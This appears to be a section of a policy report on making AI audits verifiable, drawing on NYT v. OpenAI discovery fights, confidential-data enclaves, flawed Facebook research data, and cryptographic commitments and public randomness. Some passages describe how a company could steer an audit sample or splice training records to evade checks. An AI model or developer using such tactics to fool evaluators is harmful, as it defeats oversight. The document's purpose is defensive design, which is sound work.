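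OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. Its lawyers told the court that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024) describes the disagreement as being over whether the data was deleted or merely reformatted. In either case, the publishers could not use their results in the form they had left them.

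In the incident, the publishers lost something close to an auditor's working papers. OpenAI's training data was undamaged, so they could repeat the searches, but eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that this meant redoing weeks of work. A nightly backup under the publishers' control, or an encrypted copy of their work held by a neutral party, would have avoided most of the repeated work without giving anyone a copy of the training data.

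### Twenty million chats

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs took longer. In May 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. She explained the order three days later in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). At a January hearing, she had imagined a user who used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and then deleted the chats. If such users were more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate the copying.

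OpenAI regarded the order as a serious intrusion on users' privacy. In a June objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), its lawyers called it unprecedented and said it threatened the rights of hundreds of millions of people. That autumn the two sides agreed to end the duty the order imposed for most new chats.

Meanwhile the two sides were negotiating a sample of conversations. The publishers wanted 120 million but reluctantly accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to withdraw her order to produce it and let the two sides discuss limiting production to relevant logs. Wang refused because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy would be at risk with identifying details removed and a protective order in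 place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale was wholly disproportionate to the case. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it added a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

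The publishers also questioned an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, under oath. Wang found that he had come to his first deposition poorly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the questioning, so she ordered a second. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said the second deposition had revealed an internal effort called Project Giraffe. According to them, OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data and chats for copied text, and by June 2023 had collected 78 million chats without identifying details. Yet, they said, OpenAI had told the court for two years that its existing systems could not run such searches.

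This is the publishers' reading of testimony that remains largely redacted. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied by accusing the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion yet.

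One exchange in the motion suggests that access may not be enough if a party can't find the evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI said the 78 million chats had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had spent months asking for them, and OpenAI had opposed handing them over. Either OpenAI did not know what it had supplied or it did not tell the publishers where to look. The Senate staff who read CIA documents without an index had similar trouble finding what they needed.

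### Twenty-four copies

Experts for both sides searched the logs for copied text. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a request for Stein to decide the issues without a trial, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012%. The expert for The Times and the Daily News papers reported 0.00011%, which would be about 22 copies in a sample of that size. Other publishers' experts reported lower rates for their own articles.

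The two experts' rates are so close that the count hardly seems to be in dispute, but the publishers dispute whether the sample is representative. OpenAI had replaced over a million of the chosen chats because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say 10% of the sample was replaced, although their figures come to roughly 9%.

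If the missing chats had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, they would have included about 21 copies, and the true count would be around 43 instead of 24. The rate would nearly double but would still be only about 0.0002%. The deletions that took place before anybody drew the sample could matter more than those substitutions. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after they sued, and nobody can now test whether those chats differed from the ones that remain. They also say that the sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online, so a low rate of verbatim copying from its training might not reflect their whole complaint.

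The experts also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 randomly chosen articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for several publishers used over 250 million prompts, including on GPT models that are not public, and extracted some text from fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works. OpenAI cites these figures in its brief as evidence that copying is rare, but the publishers' experts could choose their own prompts and contest that interpretation. Opponents who can run their own tests on an unreleased model can challenge an AI finding much more effectively than those who can only read the company's results.

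The public can check very little of this. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) notes that redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material. The judge and the opposing lawyers can see more, so the redactions leave the public relying on the court but need not stop the publishers from contesting OpenAI's evidence.

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still relying on the disputed sample in October, when it opposed the publishers' own request for judgment. The last briefs were due on 6 November, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reported no hearing date. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups that day. Hendrix reported that, as of mid-November, Stein had not yet ruled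 on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

### Why the publishers could keep pressing

The publishers had money at stake and their own experts, so they had good reason to doubt OpenAI's answers. They first saw the name Giraffe in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email, and kept asking about it for nearly two years. An evaluator who spends six weeks inside a company and hopes to return may not pursue an odd file name for that long.

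They could also ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the evidence. OpenAI objected to producing the 20 million chats, lost, asked for reconsideration, lost again and appealed to Stein before it handed over a usable version. Negotiation alone would probably have ended much earlier, with a smaller sample or none.

The court's record mattered too. The transcript of the September 2024 hearing includes OpenAI's statement about its search tools, and Monaco signed five declarations. The publishers could ask the judge to compare those statements with his testimony in April 2026. If they lose, they can use the same record on appeal. If a company reassured an evaluator in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the reassurance would be much harder to check two years later.

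### What a contract could copy

Embedded evaluators already face restrictions like those courts impose, since they work on company devices and often on company premises. A contract could add some of the protections that courts provide alongside those restrictions.

| Court practice | Possible contract term | Likely cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered printouts | The evaluator may export the excerpts that support a finding, and the company keeps an identical set | Some hours of review for each batch |
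| The lawyers' archive | The evaluator keeps its notes, analyses and file lists under a lasting duty of confidentiality | Secure storage |
| Rule 26 disclosure | The evaluator lists all the evidence it considered, including samples it rejected | Little, if the evaluator keeps the list while working |
| Rule 1006 access to originals | The company preserves the originals for a fixed period and shows them to an approved second expert on request | Storage, and the expert's fee if somebody asks |
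| Rule 706 neutral expert | Both sides name an expert in advance to settle disputed judgements | A fee and probably several weeks, but only after a dispute |
| Rule 37(e) sanctions | If the company loses files it promised to keep, the evaluator may say so publicly and treat the related claim as unverified | None unless files go missing |

Removing personal data would add some work. Monaco estimated in August 2025 that removing identifying details from 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. Doing the same for 10,000 agent transcripts should take much less work, but someone would still have to check that the software had not also removed evidence.

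A contract could also copy the template's rules for disputes over confidentiality. A party that marks material as confidential must justify the label if the other side challenges it. If they cannot agree, the party that applied the label must ask the judge to uphold it, within 21 days of the challenge or sooner if talks fail, or the label lapses. The template also forbids marking documents in bulk without considering each one. An AI company could accept the same rules for redactions, with an independent referee in place of the judge. Anthropic would then have had to defend each redaction in METR's report separately, and some might have been removed.

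The deadlines would have to be shorter for an audit, however. Under the template, a company can take 14 days to object to an expert, and the two sides then have another seven to confer. Those three weeks would use up half of Transluce's six-week pilot before a judge had read the dispute. The publishers first asked for chat logs in May 2024 and waited about 20 months for a usable sample, through at least 14 motions and 11 hearings by their count. In that time, an AI company might replace the model being audited several times.

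Contracts are much less useful for compelling a reluctant company. The closest substitute is arbitration, but the company must first agree to a contract clause that lets a private referee decide disputes. An arbitrator can order the company to produce files, and courts will normally enforce the final award. Arbitration can also stay confidential, which a company would like, but the right of appeal would be weaker because courts rarely overturn a mistaken award.

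It would be even harder to provide by contract an opponent as determined as the publishers. The company could agree to admit a second evaluator to look for errors in the first one's finding, and a foundation or government could pay that evaluator. But a member of the public would have no right to bring a challenge unless the contract granted one.

Most of the expense can be deferred until somebody disputes a finding. The file list, numbered excerpts, notes and promise to preserve the originals must be in place before the evaluator leaves, but they are fairly cheap.

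## Can results from data clean rooms and research enclaves be reproduced?

Economists who study individual tax returns or hospital records normally analyse them on a system that somebody else controls and take away only their results. A second researcher can still repeat the work if the data holder keeps the files and grants access, and a French agency now repeats such analyses for a modest fee. But repeating an analysis on the same data cannot show that the data were complete or that the system under study stayed the same, and research on Facebook has run into both problems.

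### Inside a research data enclave

A research data enclave is a supervised room or remote desktop where researchers can analyse confidential data but from which they can take only vetted results. France's main enclave is the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), which holds detailed records from the national statistics institute, the central bank and several ministries. It serves 742 institutions, according to Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*.

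Researchers first need official approval for their project. They then log in to a system that has strong identity checks and keeps the files inside it, according to its director (Gadouche, 2019). They bring their code into the system and run it there. Before a table leaves an enclave, somebody normally checks that it does not identify a person or company, as an average income for a village with two residents might. Enclaves usually also log what users do.

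*Reproducibility With Confidential Data* (2023) explains that researchers using the Bank of Portugal's data write their code on a deliberately altered copy, which gives no valid results, and bank staff then run the finished code on the originals. Researchers therefore get no usable results until someone else can run their code, so they have to make it repeatable from the start.

An AI company could let an auditor write scoring code using invented transcripts, then have its own staff run the code on the real ones. This would leak very little, but the auditor would have to trust the staff to run the code faithfully and would miss anything odd in the transcripts that the code was not written to detect.

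### What a clean room adds, and what it doesn't guarantee

A data clean room is a controlled computing service in which outsiders run approved queries on data they cannot take away. Advertisers are the main users. A newspaper and a grocery chain might each load a customer list and ask how many subscribers bought a product after seeing its advertisement. The service matches the lists and returns a total, and neither business needs to see the other's list. Keegan's *What Are “Data Clean Rooms”?* (2023) describes further controls, including limits on users, time and the number of queries, and random noise added to the answers.

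In a November 2024 staff note, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that data clean rooms neither isolate data nor ensure its quality. Companies have to configure each restriction themselves, and many services give both parties full access by default. A clean room can also add another place from which data can leak. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's statement that the work was done in a clean room unless the company discloses the settings.

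Using a clean room doesn't remove anyone's legal duties. IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, said in 2023 that whoever contributes data must make sure it complies with privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) notes that the FTC suggested in a later complaint that the recipient may have duties too. An auditor who analyses customers' chats in a clean room might share some responsibility for those chats.

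Adding noise to query results protects individuals but makes the results harder to repeat. Suppose an auditor asks how many transcripts in a set are deceptive. The true count is 6, and the clean room adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3. One query might return 4 and the next 9. Two auditors who each asked once would often get answers three or four apart, even if neither made a mistake.

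An auditor who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would typically get within about 0.3 of the true count, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of queries (3 ÷ √100 = 0.3). That would defeat the protection, so operators cap the number of queries or return the same stored answer each time. With a cap, the first auditor could use up the queries that a second would need. The operator should at least save each query with the exact answer it returned, and reserve some queries for a later check.

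### A second reviewer inside the enclave

*Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a trusted third party repeat analyses of confidential data and certify the results. The agency it described, cascad, is a French nonprofit that Pérignon founded with Christophe Hurlin. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and a later article by Pérignon describe the procedure.

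1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code with explanatory comments, and a file that lists the datasets and the version of every piece of software.
2. CASD opens a virtual machine that contains the code and the confidential data. The reviewer, who has official accreditation, can use it only during the certification.
3. The reviewer runs the code and compares the results with every number in the paper's tables and every curve or point in its figures.
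4. The reviewer reports each step, problem and discrepancy. If a journal asked for the check, its data editor decides whether the paper passes.
5. The author receives a certificate, and the paper and code normally go into a public archive.

The reviewer works from a copy of the raw data the researcher used. Afterwards the partners seal and archive the whole environment, with its data, documentation and code, according to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*, a conference paper on the scheme. That would let somebody reopen the check years later. Outsiders can read the code without permission but need accreditation to run it on the real data.

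A certification takes 15 to 30 days and costs €500. CASD pays for the first secure environment on each project and charges €2,000 for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the cheapest level of AI audit costs at least $300,000, so a comparable check would add little to the total cost unless it involved a lot of computing.

The service is still small, with CASD reporting more than 30 certifications since the pilot. Cascad has also done about 80 checks for economics journals, many of them on data that anyone can share. Pérignon argues that using one agency avoids a great deal of duplication. He and his colleagues found 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals, each of which would otherwise need its own accreditation. In a calculation for 12 leading journals, sharing one team cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330. Most of the people making this case run cascad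 or CASD, but the procedure is public and the argument about accreditation is convincing.

### How often do results match?

In cascad's largest test, 168 research teams answered the same six questions about 720 million financial transactions. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024) reports that rerunning their code on the same raw data gave exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Simpler code and better coding skills were both associated with higher reproducibility. Peer reviewers' ratings were unrelated to whether results could be reproduced, which suggests that even experts can't judge reproducibility by reading a report.

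Many of the failures have ordinary causes, such as missing files or bugs. Pérignon says that, apart from getting access to restricted data, rebuilding the original computing environment takes the most time. An AI auditor who saved only the prompts and the final score would probably leave a second evaluator with the same difficulty.

Reproduction rates for published research can be much higher. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, a large study of papers in economics and political science, found that over 85% of results were fully reproducible. It also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor faults such as missing packages. So some of those errors were probably in code that ran without problems and matched the paper. When the researchers made reasonable changes to the analysis, about 70% of the results held up.

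Cascad's reviewers check whether the code produces the published numbers, and leave the quality of the research to journal editors and referees. A cascad certificate therefore does not cover scoring errors. If a scoring script counted every refusal to answer as an honest answer, a reviewer could run it and get the same wrong rate each time. The reviewers also cannot tell whether the agency that supplied the data collected it properly.

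The certificate at least requires the data holder to admit a second person, which not every holder will do. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an influential study of chloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19, using hospital data held by the company Surgisphere. Independent reviewers tried to repeat the analysis, but Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, and the authors asked for a retraction two weeks after publication. The refusal was enough to prompt this, without anyone having to prove the finding wrong. If an AI company refuses to admit a second evaluator, however, the first evaluator's finding will normally stand.

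### Half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One is an academic consortium that arranged for researchers to study Facebook data after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Its main dataset covered web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It recorded how often people saw, clicked and shared each link, broken down by characteristics such as age, country and political leaning.

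In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data included only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had used the data for about two years. At least 110 researchers had received it, according to a *Washington Post* story excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

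Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the error when he compared the research data with a report Facebook had published that August on its most popular posts. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* explains that the report's figures did not match the data. Any of the 110 researchers could have rerun their code for two years and got the same answer, because their copies all had the same gap.

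Facebook had prepared both sets of figures, but separately and for different purposes. The Senate committee that studied the CIA's prisons similarly benefited from having emails to compare with the official cables.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues had already come across a clue that users were missing from the Social Science One data. In July 2021 they estimated that fake news made up 10% of the clicks in that data, but only 7% in independent data from the research company Nielsen, filtered to cover the same links. They considered other explanations for the gap, such as differences between phone and desktop users. Their *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2022) reports that the estimate fell to 7% with Facebook's corrected data, matching the Nielsen figure. If the missing users had clicked as many links as the others, fake news would have made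 up about 4% of their clicks.

The team's main conclusion still held after the correction. They had argued that the dataset exaggerates fake news because it leaves out less popular links, and the correction reduced the exaggeration from about fourfold to threefold. The error had also made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation. The team could measure these effects because Facebook invited them to repeat the work on corrected data. Other studies might have been affected more, particularly if they compared political and non-political users in the United States.

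### Independence by permission

Meta tried a closer collaboration for the 2020 US election, in which its staff worked with outside academics on 17 planned papers about Facebook, Instagram and politics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. The academics had the final say on analysis and wording, and they registered their plans before the data were available. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings.

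In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that showed some users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources for three months. Among 23,377 participants, the share of posts from these sources was 53.7% in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including polarisation.

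The academics never received the raw data on individual users. They could check code and ask Meta's researchers to run analyses while sharing a screen. For a later paper from the project, Meta wrote the code that turned raw platform records into research data, and the academics reviewed it. An AI evaluator who reads the exports a company chooses to share has roughly this kind of access.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's official observer, or rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with him about the assessment he had published in *Science*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, because the research had "independence by permission from Meta".

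In one of Wagner's examples, a team of academics wanted to know which users were connected to which, and Meta refused to provide this for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another team in the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. An evaluator new to a company's systems could easily fail to ask the right question.

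Meta also influenced which papers were finished first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they had told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. Early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. But experiments are also quicker to analyse, so the advice may have been sincere.

### Sixty-three changes to the feed

The most serious challenge came from outside the project and concerned a different experiment, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess. His team had compared Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

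Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed algorithm around the election, partly to limit false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. Using the Social Science One data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020, and they argued that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the original result.

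A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. If the untrustworthy share in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed scored 59.1, a difference of 40.9%. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's score by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have scored about 78, a difference of 22%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. Allowing for that, the normal algorithm's untrustworthy share would still have been about 32% lower than the newest-first feed's.

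This calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the newest-first feed. The two teams also measured different things. Guess's team counted posts from accounts with repeated misinformation reports, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets rated poorly for accuracy. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge these differences and add that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of the drop.

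The original paper included the fair general caution that results might differ under another ranking system, but it did not mention that the system had changed during the test. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If so, the academics had access to this information but left it out of what they published. The editors of *Science* decided that no correction was warranted but published an editorial to alert readers.

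Other researchers can still investigate, because the project's data are in an enclave at the University of Michigan. According to Nyhan and colleagues, academics whose university has signed an agreement may use the data to study elections or validate the findings, and staff answer requests within two to four weeks. Rerunning the feed experiment's code there should produce 40.9% again. A researcher would learn more by comparing the weeks before and after 3 November, if the archived records for that experiment include dates. Even then, the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

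### Which errors does rerunning catch?

| Error | Would a rerun on the same data catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the report does not match the code's output | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| The auditor left out a step or a file | Usually, because the code fails or gives a different answer | A complete list of files and software versions |
| The code contains a mistake | Only if the reviewer also reads it critically | A second analyst who writes new code |
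| The result depends on a debatable choice, such as a definition | No | A new analysis with other reasonable choices |
| The data are incomplete, as at Social Science One | No | A separately produced total or dataset |
| The system changed during the test, as Facebook's feed did | No | A dated list of changes, or data from another source |
| The company supplied false data | No | Evidence that the company does not control |

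Certification deals well with the first two problems and can help with the third. A second reviewer would be as vulnerable to the last three as the original auditor, however careful both were. Giglietto and Bagchi's team each found a problem by comparing sources, without special access to Facebook's systems.

### Freezing an AI test

An AI test is harder to repeat than a study of tax records because the thing under test can change or disappear. To make a rerun possible, the auditor and the company would have to save:

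- the exact version of the model, with the hidden instructions and safety filters that were active
- the prompts, and any tools or files the model could use
- the settings, such as the limit on how long the model could reason
- the scoring code and written definitions, and the exact version of any AI model that graded the answers
- every response, including those from failed or abandoned runs.

A second evaluator can score the saved responses again. This works like a cascad check and should give identical results if the scoring is automatic. It is cheap and remains possible after the company has retired the model. To find out whether the model would behave the same way again, the evaluator also needs the model itself to generate new responses.

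New responses will differ because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, using probabilities it has calculated. Even when the settings remove that randomness, computers can add rounded numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The slightly different totals can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterwards may then change.

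Suppose an auditor finds that a model answers 6 of 400 test prompts deceptively, or 1.5%. If each answer is an independent draw, a second run of the same size could produce anywhere from 1 to 15 deceptive answers without differing significantly from the first at the usual 5% level. If the company's own run produced two, it could not fairly call the auditor wrong on that basis. If both runs collected ten answers per prompt, the first would have about 60 deceptive answers in 4,000, and the rate in the second would normally fall between about 1.0% and 2.0%. Auditors should therefore run each prompt several times and state in advance how large a difference would count as a disagreement.

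A company could cheaply store the few retired checkpoints that a finding depends on, because a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The company would also have to guard the checkpoints against theft and keep software and chips that can still run them, and cascad's experience suggests that the old software would be the harder part. If the company deletes a checkpoint, the saved responses become the only direct evidence of how the model behaved.

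A certificate would also mean less at an AI company than it does at CASD. The French enclave has little stake in what an economist concludes about wages, whereas an AI company would be running the computers for a test of its own product. It could, perhaps by accident, give the second evaluator a different model from the one the first tested. Without something like hardware-isolated computing, both evaluators would have to trust the company about which model they were using.

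Companies could make some of the other errors easier to catch with little effort. During an engagement like Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, the company could keep a dated list of every change to the models, hidden instructions and filters under test, so that a change halfway through would not go unnoticed the way the 63 changes to Facebook's feed did. It could also give the evaluator totals from a system that a different team runs, such as the number of agent sessions in its billing records. If those records showed 20,000 sessions and the evaluator had received 10,000 transcripts, the evaluator could ask about the rest before leaving.

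## What can cryptographic records prove about the documents an auditor saw?

If a company keeps all the evidence after an audit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has since edited a file. Cryptography makes such edits easy to detect. An auditor who leaves every document behind can take away a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about the documents, and use it years later to check that a file the company produces is the one it showed. But this check cannot establish whether the file was accurate to begin with, or whether the company showed the auditor everything it had.

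### Hashes, commitments and salts

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

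A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix a document's content now and reveal it later. The company hashes the document and gives the auditor the hash. To open the commitment, the company produces the document, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the auditor's hash. If the company has changed even a comma, the hashes will differ.

A plain hash does not hide a short or guessable document. Suppose an internal note reads "The monitor was off on 14 July 2026", and an outsider who knows the standard wording wants to learn the date. The outsider can hash 365 versions of the sentence, one for each day of the year, and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a salt, a random string that it generates for that document and keeps secret:

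commitment = H(salt ‖ document)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The outsider would now have to guess the salt as well. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a specification for digital credentials from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends a salt of at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, and requires a new salt for each item. The company has to store the salt with the document, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

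The company also writes many of the documents itself, so it might try to prepare two versions with the same hash, one to show the auditor and one to produce later. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, but researchers have broken older hash functions, so a record meant to last ten years may need a second commitment that uses a newer hash function.

### Opening one passage of a document

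An auditor may want to cite one paragraph of a long risk review without exposing the rest. The company can divide the review into passages, salt and hash each one separately, and commit to the ordered list of hashes. Later it reveals one passage with its salt. A reader hashes the two together, finds the result in the list, and learns nothing about the other passages except how many there are. The IETF specification uses much the same method to let people prove their date of birth from a signed credential without showing their name.

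This would suit redacted audit reports. METR could have printed a hash in place of each passage that Anthropic redacted from its assessment of research speed. Readers would have learned nothing more, but if Congress obtained the passages by subpoena a year later, its staff could check whether Anthropic had changed them.

Selective disclosure can also mislead if the company opens a reassuring paragraph but not the qualification that follows it. The IETF specification notes that someone who forwards a credential can drop some of the opened items and the rest will still pass the check. A report that uses this method should therefore state how many passages the document has and which ones remain closed.

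### Ten thousand transcripts and one root

In the earlier example, an auditor reads 400 of a company's 10,000 transcripts, judges 6 to be deceptive and leaves with only a summary. Before the audit, the company could have committed to all 10,000 with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

1. The company numbers the transcripts from 0 to 9,999, gives each its own salt, and hashes it: leaf = H(0 ‖ salt ‖ transcript).
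2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).
3. It does the same with the results, level by level, until one hash remains. This is the root.

Apart from the salt, these formulas come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish documents from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.

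The company can prove that a transcript belongs to the set by supplying only the hashes a checker needs to recompute the root. In a tree of seven documents numbered 0 to 6, the proof for document 3 has three hashes: one for document 2, one covering documents 0 and 1, and one covering documents 4 to 6. The checker hashes document 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root.

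The proof grows slowly with the size of the set. Each level roughly halves the number of hashes, so 13 levels can cover 8,192 documents and 14 can cover 16,384. A proof for one transcript in 10,000 therefore needs at most 14 hashes, or 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. Its first hash is usually that of a neighbouring transcript, which the checker may not have permission to read. This is another reason to salt every transcript.

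The auditor would check all 400 proofs on the spot, then leave with the 32-byte root and a list of the 400 numbers. The company would keep the transcripts, salts and tree. If a second auditor later doubted the 1.5% figure, the company could let them reread the same 400 transcripts, and they could be sure that nobody had changed the files in the meantime.

The auditor can commit to working papers in the same way. If the auditor hashed the test plan before the first transcript arrived, and the labels and session log on the last day, nobody would be able to rewrite them later on the company's laptop without being detected. The company can recompute each hash to check that the auditor is not smuggling out anything else.

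### Drawing a sample the company cannot steer

Suppose 150 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive. A random sample of 400 would contain six of them on average, but about one sample in 480 would contain none. A company that controlled the random number generator, and had already used a model to find the deceptive transcripts, could try different starting values until it got a sample with no deceptive transcripts. This would take less than a second, and the sample would still look random.

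The auditor and the company could prevent this by using a public random value. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a format for a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes new random numbers. According to NIST, each release, called a pulse, contains 512 random bits, a time, a signature and a hash that links it to earlier pulses.

1. The company gives the auditor the root, and both sign a note that names a future pulse, such as the first one after noon the next day.
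2. When the pulse appears, the auditor computes H(pulse ‖ 1), H(pulse ‖ 2) and so on, treats each result as a large number, and divides it by 10,000. The remainder is the number of a transcript.
3. The auditor skips repeats and stops at 400.

Anyone can redo this calculation and confirm that the auditor did not draw a second sample after disliking the first. The company has to commit before the pulse appears, because if it knew the pulse first, it could reorder the transcripts until the sample was clean.

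NIST's *Usages of Public Randomness* (2019) lists selection for financial audits as a possible use. Someone who distrusted NIST could combine a pulse from its beacon with one from the League of Entropy's beacon. NIST designed its pulses to be combined this way, and each one contains a commitment to the random value in the next.

### How likely is an altered file to turn up?

Suppose that after the audit the company alters 1% of the files, or 100 of the 10,000. A checker later uses a new pulse to draw another 400 and asks the company to open them. Each file drawn has a 99% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 400 are unaltered is about

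0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

and the chance of finding at least one altered file is about 98.2%. The exact figure is 98.3%, because the checker never draws the same file twice. In general, if a fraction *f* of the files has changed, a sample of *n* detects it with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The method is much weaker against a few well-chosen changes. A sample of 400 would include at least one of ten altered files only 34% of the time, and a single altered file only 4% of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar weakness in checks on training records. A developer could splice together segments from different training runs and present them as one run. The records would be wrong only at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss.

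A company that wanted to discredit the audit would most likely alter the six deceptive transcripts. A checker can use the auditor's list to request those six by number and detect any change to them. Someone with access to all 10,000 files and salts could also recompute the root and detect a change to any file. Random sampling is for checkers whom the company lets see only a small part of the set.

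### Timestamps and public logs

A root in an auditor's notebook may not convince anybody else, since the auditor could have written it down last week. A trusted timestamp provides evidence of the date. The auditor sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both:

token = Sign(hash ‖ time)

A timestamping authority signs a document's hash and the time without seeing the document. Anyone with the authority's public key can check the signature, which shows that the hash existed by that time if the authority is honest. In the European Union, timestamps from approved providers carry a legal presumption that the data has not changed. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, aims to use them for that reason.

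Timestamps do not stop a company from making several commitments. It could prepare a hundred versions of the transcript set, timestamp all their roots, and later show a journalist whichever it liked. An append-only public log makes this visible, because everyone can see every entry and nobody can remove one without detection. In the simplest kind, each entry's hash includes the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

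Changing an old entry would change every later hash. Larger logs use Merkle trees, in which a short consistency proof shows that the new log still contains all of the old one. When the log in the seven-document example grows from four entries to seven, this proof needs only one hash.

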